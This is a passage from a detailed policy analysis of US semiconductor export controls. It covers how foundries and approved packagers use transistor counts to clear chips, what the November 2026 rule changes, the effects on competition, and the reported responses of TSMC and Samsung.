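A testing firm runs the chip, so it learns things that a packager does not, such as the chip's speed, but Note 1 requires a count. The current wording does limited harm, because Note 1 allows an approved company's count only if that company packaged the chip. But under the preamble, "processing" by an approved packager also overcomes the presumption, and a testing firm could argue that testing is a form of processing. SIA's amendment would remove that ambiguity for new applicants but would not affect the testing firms already on the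 list.

### Competition with listed companies

Exemptions would reduce the number of chips that an approved company must vouch for, but they would not change which companies BIS approves. Broadcom can clear an ordinary network switch chip with 60 billion transistors by sending TSMC a datasheet. If a Singaporean start-up sent the same datasheet for an identical chip, TSMC would have to treat the chip as a controlled AI chip and would normally need a licence to deliver it to Singapore. Customers would therefore have good reason to prefer Broadcom, even if the start-up charged less.

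BIS can answer that statements from unknown companies are what failed before 2025, and that the start-up can apply. Many of Broadcom's competitors also have authorized status. A German competitor, for example, has more paperwork but faces no transistor limit.

That answer will weaken as authorized status runs out after the end of 2026 and more designers need a place on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the committee would judge later applicants by the factors used for the original lists, including a long history of buying advanced chips, which a start-up lacks. The regulation leaves this factor out and accepts "credible plans", so the committee could be lenient, but a new designer cannot count on that.

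The packager list also affects competition. An unlisted packager can lose orders however good its work is, because it cannot clear chips for designers that rely on the transistor count. Foundries gain a selling point for their own packaging services. Approved packagers also benefit from keeping the transistor-count routes open. 이 reported fears that the November 2026 restrictions would hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers.

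SIA did not discuss how new designers would fare. Its competition argument was about American packagers losing work to foreign ones, and its request on subsidiaries would extend the benefits of being listed. Its members make up nearly all of the US industry by revenue, so they presumably include many of the listed chip companies. SIA's silence therefore does not show that small designers are content.

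BIS could help new designers more directly by letting an independent laboratory measure their chips. An unlisted company could then use evidence about a chip to clear it, regardless of the chip's size or who packaged it. But the laboratory would need samples, which the foundry would also have to presume were AI chips, so the scheme would work only with an exemption for prototypes like the one SIA requested.

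## The case for a stricter rule and the November 2026 changes

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) wanted BIS to check fewer chips, but others thought the foundry controls already let too many through. Under the January 2025 text, a designer in Shanghai, or its affiliate in Singapore, only had to keep the package under 30 billion transistors and have the foundry or an approved packager confirm the count. The foundry could then ship without a 3A090.a licence, and nobody had to tell BIS who the designer was.

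### What the transistor count left unchecked

BIS keeps Chinese-owned companies off the approved designer list because they could be heavily pressured to mislead a foundry. Yet in January 2025 it let the same companies order chips made on TSMC's most advanced processes if another party counted the transistors. The ownership test for authorized designers did not apply to orders that relied on this count, and screening against the Entity List does little to catch a shell company with no history.

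The obvious reply is that the transistor count does not depend on the designer's honesty. If ASE measures the dies and arrives at 20 billion transistors, that figure is equally reliable whether the chip comes from Shanghai or Munich. A critic who wants to treat the two differently has to argue either that the count is unreliable or that the United States should care who uses an advanced foundry even when the chip is harmless.

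The count has weaknesses because the designer pays the packager and a transistor count does not measure performance. A designer from any country could exploit these weaknesses, but the motive to do so varies. A German company can buy powerful AI chips from Nvidia, while a Chinese company has far fewer legal ways to get them and so has more reason to design around a transistor limit or pressure a packager.

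The argument about who uses the foundry holds even if every count is accurate. A company that develops a modest chip on a 7-nanometer process trains its engineers in that process and creates circuit blocks it can reuse in a larger chip. An unnamed source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements behind those orders.

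BIS would also have had trouble noticing abuse, because nobody sent it regular reports on chips cleared by transistor count. If few cases of abuse are known, that may only be because nobody was looking for them.

Failing to catch one dishonest customer can be costly. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to BIS in August 2026 that TSMC had made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, and that Huawei had obtained millions of dies through Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Moolenaar added that TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion. That matches the civil cap of twice the value of the transaction.

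The January 2025 rule was meant to prevent a repeat. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, described shell companies and intermediary design firms as the way Chinese companies got around the controls, and presented the rule as a response to that practice. But an intermediary design firm could still use the transistor count, and Note 1 did not require anyone to ask whom the firm was working for.

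### Complaints about enforcement

Public criticism before November 2026 focused more on enforcement than on approved packagers. Moolenaar called the foundry rule "indispensable" and wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, foundries had followed it. But he worried that BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule might lead a foundry to ship uncleared dies to an unlisted designer outside China.

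He proposed that BIS either issue guidance confirming that foundries still needed a licence for every destination, or formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers. He also asked BIS to tell the committee by the end of August whether it had found any diversion by companies that ignored the foundry rule.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, had raised a similar point a few months earlier, after BIS issued its 31 May guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*, he objected that BIS had not made clear whether it was also enforcing TSMC's duty to investigate its customers. Without that check, a subsidiary might still be able to buy manufacturing capacity from TSMC. The complaint is fair, because a licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries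 only works if the foundry can identify them.

Moolenaar did not ask BIS to stop accepting packagers' counts. He mentioned the exceptions to the licence requirement without objecting to them. In that respect the November rule went further than he had requested.

### What changed in Note 1

According to 이, the amendment removes the foundry's and the approved packager's transistor counts for some designers, leaving only the designer's datasheet. This applies if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five countries that BIS added to the licence requirement in November.

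Morrison Foerster also describes this ownership test. BIS's summary mentions only location, so a reader could miss that a designer in Tokyo with a Chinese parent has also lost the count.

The datasheet is less useful to these designers than it seems. Companies based in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates cannot be authorized designers, so they must get onto the approved list, which Chinese companies cannot join.

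| Designer | What could overcome the presumption before 19 November 2026 | What can overcome it now |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Broadcom | Its datasheet or a count | No change |
| Authorized, with German headquarters and owners | Its datasheet or a count | No change |
| Authorized, with German headquarters and an Emirati parent | Its datasheet or a count | Its datasheet while it is authorized, then nothing unless BIS approves it |
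| Unlisted, in the Philippines with Philippine owners | A count | No change |
| Unlisted, in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates with local owners | A count | Nothing unless BIS approves it |
| Unlisted, in Israel with Israeli owners | A count | Unclear, because 이's account and BIS's summary differ |
| In China | A count | Nothing |
| In any country, with a Chinese ultimate parent | A count | Nothing |

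The Philippine designer keeps the count because the Philippines is in none of the country groups that lost it. The designer also can't become an authorized designer, so BIS still has no regular source of information about it. If the company later moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would lose the count even if its chips stayed the same.

Some press accounts instead describe the change as the end of an exemption for chips with uses other than AI. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, writes that chipmakers could previously argue that a phone processor fell outside the controls because of its purpose. That is probably a loose description of the transistor count. A weak phone processor is still not a 3A090.a chip, but an affected designer no longer has anyone whose statement the foundry may accept as proof of that.

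### What an affected designer can do

Even if the count is lost, whether a shipment needs a licence still depends on the destination and the companies involved. Suppose a Singaporean-owned designer has TSMC make a chip for cars, ASE package it in Taiwan, and a parts maker in Germany take delivery. The destination rules, as Morrison Foerster outlines them, don't require a licence for either shipment. Sending the same chips to the designer's own warehouse in Singapore would require one.

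Chinese-owned designers have far fewer ways to avoid the existing requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it as covering chips exported "for" companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, so sending the chips to a third country should not exempt them.

The amendment may cover an unlisted American company's design subsidiary in Singapore because of the subsidiary's location. But shipments to Singapore for companies with a US parent are exempt from the new licence requirement if the exporter reports them. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. For such a company, losing the count may therefore add paperwork without creating a need for a licence.

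A designer that needs a licence can wait for one or redesign the chip for an older process. Two people familiar with TSMC's guidance told Reuters that it generally limits affected Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometer processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The presumption does not cover chips made on those processes, so TSMC's conditions on memory and packaging go beyond what Note 1 requires. They may reflect other controls, because high-bandwidth memory has its own entry in the export regulations.

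Many products cannot move to an older process. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometer graphics chip, the GM200, has about 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimeters, or roughly 13 million per square millimeter. At that density, the 19 billion transistors in Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor would take up more than 1,400 square millimeters. Standard lithography machines cannot print a die larger than about 860 square millimeters, so a current phone processor could not be moved to 28 nanometers. Simpler chips, such as a basic car door controller, could move without much trouble.

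The amendment also gave designers little time to adjust. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way when the rule took effect. A wafer can spend three months or more in an advanced factory, so orders still in production on 19 November are unlikely to qualify.

### The government's reasons

BIS writes in its summary of the rule that the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced foundries elsewhere. In January 2025, BIS wanted to know whether a particular chip was an AI chip, and a count by a trusted company was supposed to answer that. It now also wants to know who is using the foundry. A licence application serves that purpose better, because officials learn the designer, the chip and the buyer before anything ships.

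이 reports that a more specific aim is to stop front companies in Southeast Asia from dividing a design so that each chip stays under the transistor limit. Closing both kinds of count removes the benefit of doing so, at least for companies in the listed places.

BIS (2026) discusses none of this in its public announcement, which covers only the rule's main subject, remote access to chips in foreign data centers. BIS says there that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department used a 2018 statute to issue the rule without prior notice and comment. BIS had also issued the January 2025 rule without a proposal, but companies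 had two weeks before they had to comply. The new rule took effect the day it was published, three days after BIS released the text.

The case for the change is strongest for Chinese-owned designers, because BIS had already decided that it could not rely on their statements. Requiring a licence for their advanced chips is a natural extension of that decision, but the government must now examine many chips that pose no danger.

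The same case is harder to make for a Singaporean-owned designer. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence of diversion in the five added countries, and does not establish how much more diversion new licence requirements would prevent than better enforcement would. Even with good evidence about shipments, the link to chip design would be weak. If smugglers move Nvidia servers through Malaysia, BIS has reason to watch what enters and leaves the country, but that doesn't mean ASE will miscount a Malaysian designer's chip.

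BIS could answer, correctly, that it cannot tell an honest Malaysian designer from a Chinese front company until it has vetted both, but the same problem exists in countries the amendment leaves alone. A company in Taiwan or Japan that conceals a Chinese owner can still present itself as an authorized designer and offer a datasheet, with no transistor limit, if the foundry believes its answers on the vetting form. TSMC appears to take this risk seriously, since its guidance requires checks on orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan as well as in Southeast Asia. The gap should narrow after 31 December 2026, once authorized designers must also have applied for the approved list and so disclosed their ownership to the government.

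The rule also addresses part of Moolenaar's August letter. By amending Note 1, BIS has made clear that the foundry rule is still in force, and it has formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. But neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's outline mentions the separate worldwide licence requirement that Moolenaar proposed for foundries. Under it, TSMC and ASE would have needed a licence or an exception at every step for the Singaporean designer's car chips.

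The rule came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around him. According to Stan, Huang had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The diversion remains an allegation, and Bureaucracy Times notes that the rule does not name Megaspeed as its cause. The allegation concerns where controlled chips went after Nvidia sold them, not a false datasheet, so it is weak evidence of whether a foundry can trust Nvidia's performance figures. It could affect Nvidia's place on the list, because the committee considers how well a company guards against diversion. The Straits Times still counted Nvidia among the approved designers on 20 November.

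### Phone chips and Korean packagers

The foundries Samsung and TSMC reacted within days, telling Chinese customers that they would stop some shipments until the US government granted licences, the Financial Times reported on 19 November. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, by the South Korean journalist 박 (2026), relays that report, which named two of Samsung's Chinese customers: Kunlun, the AI chip business of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Not all of their chips were affected, and the volume of paused shipments was unknown.

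Kunlun's presence gives the critics some support, since it suggests that the affected customers include AI chip designers as well as phone makers. But it does not show that anyone broke the rules, because a chip built for AI can still fall below the 3A090.a thresholds, and the report does not establish which chips Samsung held back.

The most common objection is that the rule now covers chips nobody is worried about. An industry source told the Financial Times that the US government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production. It is reasonable to expect approval, because a phone processor that performs 50 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a total processing performance of 400, far below the limit in BIS's case-by-case policy for China. However, that policy requires chips to be commercially available, and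 a processor that a phone maker designs for its own handsets may not qualify. The delay is also a serious problem, because phone makers plan each new model around a launch date and cannot use a processor that arrives half a year late.

BIS could have avoided much of this by keeping the count for small chips without high-bandwidth memory, similar to SIA's compromise on an exemption. That would have let most car chips through, but the government would not have had the oversight it wanted. A Chinese designer could have kept using advanced processes for small chips without applying for anything.

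Foundries may also be stricter than the rule requires. According to Faisal, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had put some non-Chinese designers' shipments on hold while it reviewed its compliance. TSMC's guidance covers major shareholders as well as parent companies, whereas the amendment depends on the ultimate parent. A designer one-fifth owned by a Chinese investor could therefore keep the count under Note 1 and still face delays at TSMC. TSMC's caution is understandable, since it may owe $1 billion over a customer it misjudged.

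Singapore's government was reviewing the rule in mid-November and discussing its scope with US officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). It was also looking for ways to give Singaporean companies trusted access to advanced chips. Authorized status would be an obvious way to do this for designers. BIS could add Singapore to the rule by name, as it did Taiwan. Foundries would then vet Singaporean designers and report on them every quarter, giving BIS more information than it got from the old transistor counts.

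이 reports concern in South Korea that Samsung's foundry and the country's packagers will lose orders from small and medium-sized designers. Samsung could lose both foundry and packaging orders, since it makes chips for these customers and can also package them and attest to the count.

The fears are plausible, but they are not yet estimates of lost orders. Some customers will obtain licences and come back. Korean companies are unlikely to lose this business to Taiwanese competitors, because the same restriction applies to every foundry and packager subject to US rules. The orders most at risk are those that Chinese designers can move to SMIC, which has limited capacity for advanced chips.

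Being on the approved list is now worth less to packagers. They can still clear chips for unlisted designers in places like the Philippines, and for companies elsewhere that don't want to share information with their foundry. But they can no longer clear chips for Chinese designers or for most designers in Southeast Asia. Demand for their counts could recover somewhat from the middle of 2027, when designers in countries such as Germany and South Korea begin to lose their authorized status if BIS has not approved them.

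## Whether transistor counts identify AI chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the advocates of stricter controls disagree partly about how well a transistor count indicates computing power. A packager that correctly counts the transistors in a package can still clear a powerful AI chip, or be unable to clear a laptop processor that does very little AI arithmetic.

### Two ways to count

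The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows two methods of counting transistors. The simpler one multiplies the die area by the transistor density of the process. It tends to overstate the count because published densities describe tightly packed logic, and real chips also need room for wiring, power lines and external connections.

One common formula, which Mark Bohr of Intel promoted in 2017, combines two standard building blocks. One is a simple logic gate (a two-input NAND gate), and the other is a scan flip-flop, a larger circuit that stores one bit:

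density = 0.6 × (transistors in the gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop ÷ its area)

*The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, from the semiconductor analysis site Angstronomics, criticizes estimates that apply this model to transistor dimensions alone. A flip-flop can take up more or less space on the same process, depending on how tightly the foundry can pack the wiring above it. Designers also use larger versions of a gate where they need more speed, so the same logical function takes up more area. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, from All About Industries, adds that the area figures foundries provide come from their own test chips and reference blocks.

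The error varies a lot between chips. Nvidia's A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At 90 million per square millimetre, a typical figure for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, the estimate is 74 billion, or 37 per cent too high. Apple's M1 Pro, a laptop processor from 2021, has 33.7 billion transistors on about 245 square millimetres of 5-nanometre silicon. At 138 million per square millimetre, the estimate is 33.8 billion, which is almost exact.

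BIS says that a company whose estimate is below the limit can be confident that the die's actual transistor count is too. This is usually right, but chips with a lot of built-in memory can be exceptions, because memory cells pack transistors more tightly than logic does. GlobalFoundries made the first AI processor of the American company Groq on a 14-nanometer process. The chip has 26.8 billion transistors on 725 square millimetres, about 11 billion of them in its 230 megabytes of memory. At roughly 33 million transistors per square millimetre, a typical figure for that process, the estimate would be 24 billion.

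BIS also doesn't say whose density figure to use. Early estimates for TSMC's 5-nanometer process were around 171 million transistors per square millimetre, while later ones are nearer 138 million. A die of 200 square millimetres has 34 billion transistors by the first figure and 28 billion by the second, so whether a packager can clear it depends on which figure is used. A foundry knows its own process better than outside analysts do, but to calculate a density it still has to choose between the denser and faster versions of its circuit building blocks.

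For close cases, BIS allows a count from the layout file. Standard verification software counts the places where the shape of a transistor's gate crosses the silicon that carries its current. BIS tells companies to include both active and passive transistors, which seems to cover the dummy ones that SIA wanted left out. This method is much more accurate than estimating from area, and it can clear an honest customer whose die has fewer transistors than its area suggests. For a 7-nanometer die of 400 square millimetres, the area estimate is 36 billion transistors, but the layout count will be about 26 billion if the die's real density matches the A100's.

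### Adding up the dies

If the dies in a package come from different processes, the packager has to use a separate density for each when adding up the transistors. Suppose a package contains a 5-nanometer die of 100 square millimetres, a 7-nanometer die of 150 square millimetres and an input-output die made on an old 28-nanometer planar process. The first two have an estimated 13.8 billion and 13.5 billion transistors. The third doesn't count, so the total is 27.3 billion, just under the basic limit.

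AMD's MI455X, a data center AI chip, has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies, an average of about 27 billion per die, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*. A foundry that checked dies one at a time could have found many of them under 30 billion, even though the package total is more than ten times that.

Adding up the dies also counts transistors that do no arithmetic. AMD's earlier MI300A stacks nine compute dies on four base dies that handle cache memory and data traffic, according to an article by the circuit board supplier ALLPCB. The base dies use a 6-nanometer process, so all their transistors count toward the total.

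### How large a die can be

The table gives the area at which one die reaches 30 billion transistors by the density method, using rounded published estimates for TSMC's processes.

| Process | Transistors per square millimetre | Die area at 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nanometers | 29 million | 1,034 square millimetres |
| 7 nanometers | 90 million | 333 square millimetres |
| 5 nanometers | 138 million | 217 square millimetres |
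| 3 nanometers | 216 million | 139 square millimetres |

The largest die that lithography machines can print is about 860 square millimetres. At 16 nanometers, a die that size has an estimated 25 billion transistors, so a package needs at least two dies to reach the limit of 30 billion. Some rival processes of the same generation are slightly denser. Intel gave a density of 37.5 million transistors per square millimetre for its 14-nanometer process, at which an 800-square-millimetre die would just reach the limit.

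For most 16-nanometer designs, the transistor count of a single-die chip adds no information beyond the node. The foundry or approved packager still has to attest to the count, even though the result is known in advance. At 3 nanometers, an ordinary laptop processor can reach the threshold, because 139 square millimetres is enough to do so and is a normal size for such a chip.

### Ordinary chips above the limit

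Consumer processors passed 30 billion transistors years before BIS chose that number. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, the consumer processor with the most transistors is Apple's M3 Ultra, a two-die desktop processor with 184 billion. That is more than three times the A100's count.

The M1 Pro is a clearer false alarm because its performance is so low. Apple rates its graphics unit at 5.2 trillion operations per second and its neural network unit at 11 trillion. If the graphics figure is for 32-bit numbers and the neural network figure is for 16-bit numbers, the total processing performance is about 340:

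5.2 × 32 + 11 × 16 ≈ 342

The central processor cores add a little more, but the chip's performance remains far below 1,600, the lowest that 3A090.a covers. Before 2027, however, no one can use the chip's transistor count to show that 3A090.a doesn't cover it, because the count is too high.

Apple and most other large makers of laptop, server and network chips can simply send their foundries a datasheet. False alarms therefore affect designers that are neither approved nor authorized. This group will probably grow from mid-2027 as authorized status expires.

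### AI chips below the limit

Misses are more serious for a rule about national security. The A100, with a total processing performance of 4,992, is a useful yardstick because it only just exceeds the higher threshold. Imagine a smaller chip with the same proportions and a performance of 1,600:

- area: 826 × 1,600 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 265 square millimetres;
- transistors: 54.2 billion × 1,600 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 17.4 billion.

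The performance density stays at 6.04, above the limit of 5.92, so the chip falls under 3A090.a if it is for data centers. Yet the chip has little more than half the transistors that the transistor limit allows. Even the density method, which overstates the number, gives only about 24 billion, so an approved packager could honestly clear the chip.

Newer designs widen the gap. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance of about 15,800. A chip with the same proportions and just under 30 billion transistors would have a performance of about 5,900, above even the 4,800 threshold. Three of these chips would have a higher combined peak rate than one H100. If the packager used die area instead of the layout file, the largest chip it could clear would be about 217 square millimetres, with a performance of roughly 4,200, and would still be in 3A090.a because of its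 density. A real design would not scale down in exact proportion, since memory controllers and external connections also take up space on a small die, but the margin is large.

Groq's processor is a real example of a chip that meets the higher threshold on its own with 26.8 billion transistors. The company has advertised up to 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance of 6,000. The chip's manufacturing process is at the very edge of what the presumption covers. Groq is American, so its foundry could ask it for a datasheet, and an accurate one would confirm the presumption. But if an unlisted designer had ordered the same chip under the January 2025 text, a transistor count would have been enough to overcome the presumption.

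The next table compares several chips. The performance figures leave out the shortcut for sparse data, as BIS requires.

| Chip | Transistors | Total processing performance | Performance per billion transistors | Meets a 3A090.a threshold? | Can a count below 30 billion clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 Pro | 33.7 billion | about 340 | 10 | No | No (false alarm) |
| Nvidia V100 | 21.1 billion | 2,000 | 95 | No | Yes |
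| Nvidia L4 | 35.8 billion | 1,936 | 54 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 54.2 billion | 4,992 | 92 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 15,800 | 198 | Yes | No |
| Groq's first processor | 26.8 billion | 6,000 | 224 | Yes | Yes (miss) |

The V100, a data center chip from 2017, does about as much arithmetic as the L4 but falls outside 3A090.a because its large die gives it a performance density of only about 2.5. Performance per transistor differs more than twentyfold between the M1 Pro and Groq's processor. The designer decides how much of the die to devote to multipliers, and a transistor count doesn't separate these from the rest of the chip. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025*, from an electronics trade fair's news site, treats the count as a sign of both processing and storage capability, which is reasonable for a general description but too coarse for sorting chips near a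 legal threshold.

Clearing a chip by its transistor count does not change its legal classification. TSMC needs no licence to ship the 17-billion-transistor chip to a designer in Manila, but the designer must classify the chip by its real performance before sending it on, and would need a licence to send it to China. TSMC also could not safely rely on the count if it knew how fast the chip ran. In these cases the count therefore fails to detect a controlled chip, and a dishonest designer will not correct the mistake.

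BIS says a chip under the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That may well be true of the orders foundries normally receive, since most chips with 17 billion transistors are phone or laptop processors. But someone trying to get around the controls chooses a design with the limit in mind, so a foundry can infer little about that customer's chip from its usual orders. The November 2026 rule reduces this risk by no longer letting Chinese-owned designers rely on the transistor count, provided the foundry discovers who owns them.

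### What high-bandwidth memory adds to the test

An AI chip can multiply numbers only as fast as its memory supplies them. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for each new token (a word or part of one). A model with 7 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 14 gigabytes. The L4's ordinary graphics memory delivers about 300 gigabytes per second, so the chip can read the model at most 21 times a second. The larger version of the A100 has high-bandwidth memory that delivers about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read the model up to about 143 times a second. That makes it nearly seven times as fast as the L4 for this task, although its peak arithmetic rate is only about 2.6 times as high.

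Packagers are also well placed to attest to this memory, because they mount it and cannot easily overlook it. Customers would find it hard to add the memory later. BIS defines high-bandwidth memory in its control list by data rate per square millimetre, whether or not the memory follows industry standards, which makes it harder to avoid the definition by selling similar memory under another name.

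BIS gave high-bandwidth memory a surprisingly small role. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) described the rule as focused on chips with more than 30 billion transistors that are packaged with high-bandwidth memory. That description fits Red Flag 19 better than Note 1, where the memory matters only for the higher transistor limits that apply from 2027. A packager could therefore clear the 17-billion-transistor AI chip even if it is packaged with high-bandwidth memory. Few phone or car processors use such memory, so its presence would be a useful warning sign. BIS could close part of the gap by setting a lower transistor limit for packages that contain it.

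HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, may unintentionally close some of the gap. Each memory stack rests on a base die, which manufacturers have begun making on advanced logic processes for HBM4. BIS's transistor total covers every advanced logic die in the package, but BIS does not say whether a base die counts as one. If it does, a base die of 110 square millimetres with 138 million transistors per square millimetre would add about 15 billion transistors, and two stacks would put a package over the limit by themselves.

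A chip without high-bandwidth memory is not necessarily harmless. Groq's processor keeps data in its built-in memory instead, as does Cerebras's Wafer Scale Engine 2, an AI processor that occupies most of a wafer. The Cerebras chip, however, has 2.6 trillion transistors according to Surf Wiki, too many to pass a transistor-count test.

### Whether another limit would work better

BIS does not explain in the foundry rule how it arrived at 30 billion transistors. The best technical argument for the figure is that most leading AI chips far exceed it, so a customer who ordered a copy of one would be well over the limit. The article on ALLPCB's website says that typical chips for training AI have reached the largest size lithography machines can print, with around 100 billion transistors. Huawei's original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, would also have exceeded the limit. Its main die measured 456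 square millimetres, which at 90 million transistors per square millimetre comes to 41 billion.

Lowering the limit enough to catch smaller AI chips would create many more false alarms. To exclude every chip with the A100's proportions and a performance of 1,600, BIS would need a limit of about 17 billion transistors. For the H100's proportions, it would need about 8 billion:

80 billion × 1,600 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 8.1 billion

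Xiaomi's XRING O1 phone processor, which has 19 billion transistors, would fail both. The same calculation weakens SIA's case for exempting chips below 10 billion transistors. A chip with the H100's proportions and 10 billion transistors would have a performance of nearly 2,000 and a density of about 19, well within the range that 3A090.a controls. SIA may still be right that few people would train a model on chips so small, because they would need many of them and fast links between them.

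Raising the limit over time has the opposite drawback. Apple's basic laptop processor went from 16 billion transistors in 2020 to 28 billion in 2024. At that pace, about 15 per cent a year, it would have about 56 billion in 2029, when the limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory reaches 40 billion. The schedule is therefore too slow to spare ordinary laptop chips, but fast enough to let through the L4, which has 35.8 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. The L4 would still narrowly exceed the 2027 limit of 35 billion. In 2029 a packager with access to the layout file could clear the L4, even though BIS's main argument against Red Flag 19 concerned chips like it.

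Restricting the higher limits to packages without high-bandwidth memory reduces the harm, since chips like the L4 run large models more slowly. But 3A090.a still covers them, because neither threshold takes memory into account.

Under the licensing policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in January 2026, exporters that want to send chips of roughly the H200's class to China must have an independent laboratory in the United States directly verify the chips' performance. A laboratory can do this by running a finished chip and comparing the result with the datasheet, but it cannot test an unpackaged die this way. A foundry usually has to decide whether to ship while the die is still unpackaged. At least an estimate of the transistor count is available by then, and a performance test could follow once the packager has a working chip.

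## What has happened in practice since January 2025

A transistor count is useful only if companies report it truthfully, and the checking has to be easy enough that honest designers can still get chips. The evidence on both points is uneven. Journalists have described in some detail how foundries responded to the rule, and analysts have identified a few Chinese chips that foreign foundries made under it, but hardly anyone outside BIS and the companies can check whether a particular attestation was true.

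### TSMC's notices to Chinese designers

TSMC told many Chinese designers that from 31 January 2025 it would stop shipping their chips at 16/14 nanometers and below unless an approved packager packaged and certified them, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025). Wang's *TSMC tightens restrictions on Chinese IC firms* adds that TSMC required a copy of the packager's certification before it released any chips, and did not accept a customer's word that it had hired ASE, for example.

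Both accounts, and a similar one from TechNode (2025), rely on the Chinese trade news site ijiwei. But *TSMC cautious as US export rules disrupt China’s chip sector* (2025) relays reporting by Nikkei Asia, which heard the same from two sources of its own, so there is little reason to doubt that TSMC sent the notices. Reports of what happened to the designers afterwards are weaker, because they come mostly from people ijiwei did not name.

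Nikkei Asia's sources said that designers without an approved packager faced severe delays and that the disruption was worse than expected. They also called TSMC extremely cautious. The reported delays are plausible because companies had 15 days between the rule's publication and the compliance date, and Lunar New Year fell within that period. Designers also usually pick a packager well before the wafers are finished, since the packager has to prepare tooling and test programs for the chip.

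One of ijiwei's sources went further and said that for certain sensitive orders, some designers had to hand over the whole process, from tape-out (sending the finished design to the foundry) to final testing, and could not intervene. Note 1 requires nothing like this, but the practice would address a weakness, because a customer that cannot redirect its dies also cannot add one to the package after the packager has attested to the count. A single anonymous source is not enough to show how common the practice was.

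The notices are good evidence that the rule changed how TSMC, the largest foundry, behaved. TSMC stopped relying on Chinese customers' own statements when shipping chips and began asking for a document from a company that BIS had vetted. The notices do not show whether the document was accurate.

### What the change cost

On the day the rule took effect, TrendForce's *US Export Control Updates Announced on January 16th* (2025) forecast that the effect on TSMC would be 1 to 3 per cent of revenue. That would have been roughly $0.9 billion to $2.7 billion on TSMC's 2024 sales.

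Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China* also predicted only a minor effect, partly because TSMC earns over 70 per cent of its revenue from 7-nanometer and more advanced processes. That is a poor reason, since the rule covers those processes too. A better reason is that most of TSMC's revenue comes from American customers, many of them approved designers.

TSMC's quarterly results allow a rough check of TrendForce's range. Customers based in China supplied 9 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2024, 7 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 and 9 per cent in the second. In dollars, revenue from these customers fell from about $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion, then rose to $2.7 billion. The fall was about 2 per cent of TSMC's total quarterly revenue, which is within TrendForce's range, but it lasted only one quarter.

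A short disruption while designers found new packagers could explain this pattern, as could a rush of orders late in 2024 followed by an ordinary seasonal dip. The figures can rule out a large and lasting loss for TSMC, but they cannot measure a small one because they include chips made on older processes, which the rule does not cover.

The harm to designers is harder to measure. If a start-up in Shanghai missed a product launch, the loss would not show up in TSMC's results if another customer took its place. The effect on packagers is also hard to measure. JCET must have lost some work on dies from TSMC, but it packages many other chips, so its total revenue could rise in the same year. Gains at ASE or Amkor would be just as hard to isolate, because American demand for AI chips was raising packaging sales anyway.

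Some orders may also have left the system by moving to SMIC. DIGITIMES's *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC* raised this possibility soon after the notices. Such a move has mixed effects for the US government. The designer loses access to a better foundry, but SMIC gains a customer, and BIS loses whatever it could have learned through TSMC.

Designers that stayed seem to have adapted. 박 relays a November 2026 Financial Times report that some Chinese companies had been getting chips without a licence after independent packagers confirmed through their counts that the chips were not controlled.

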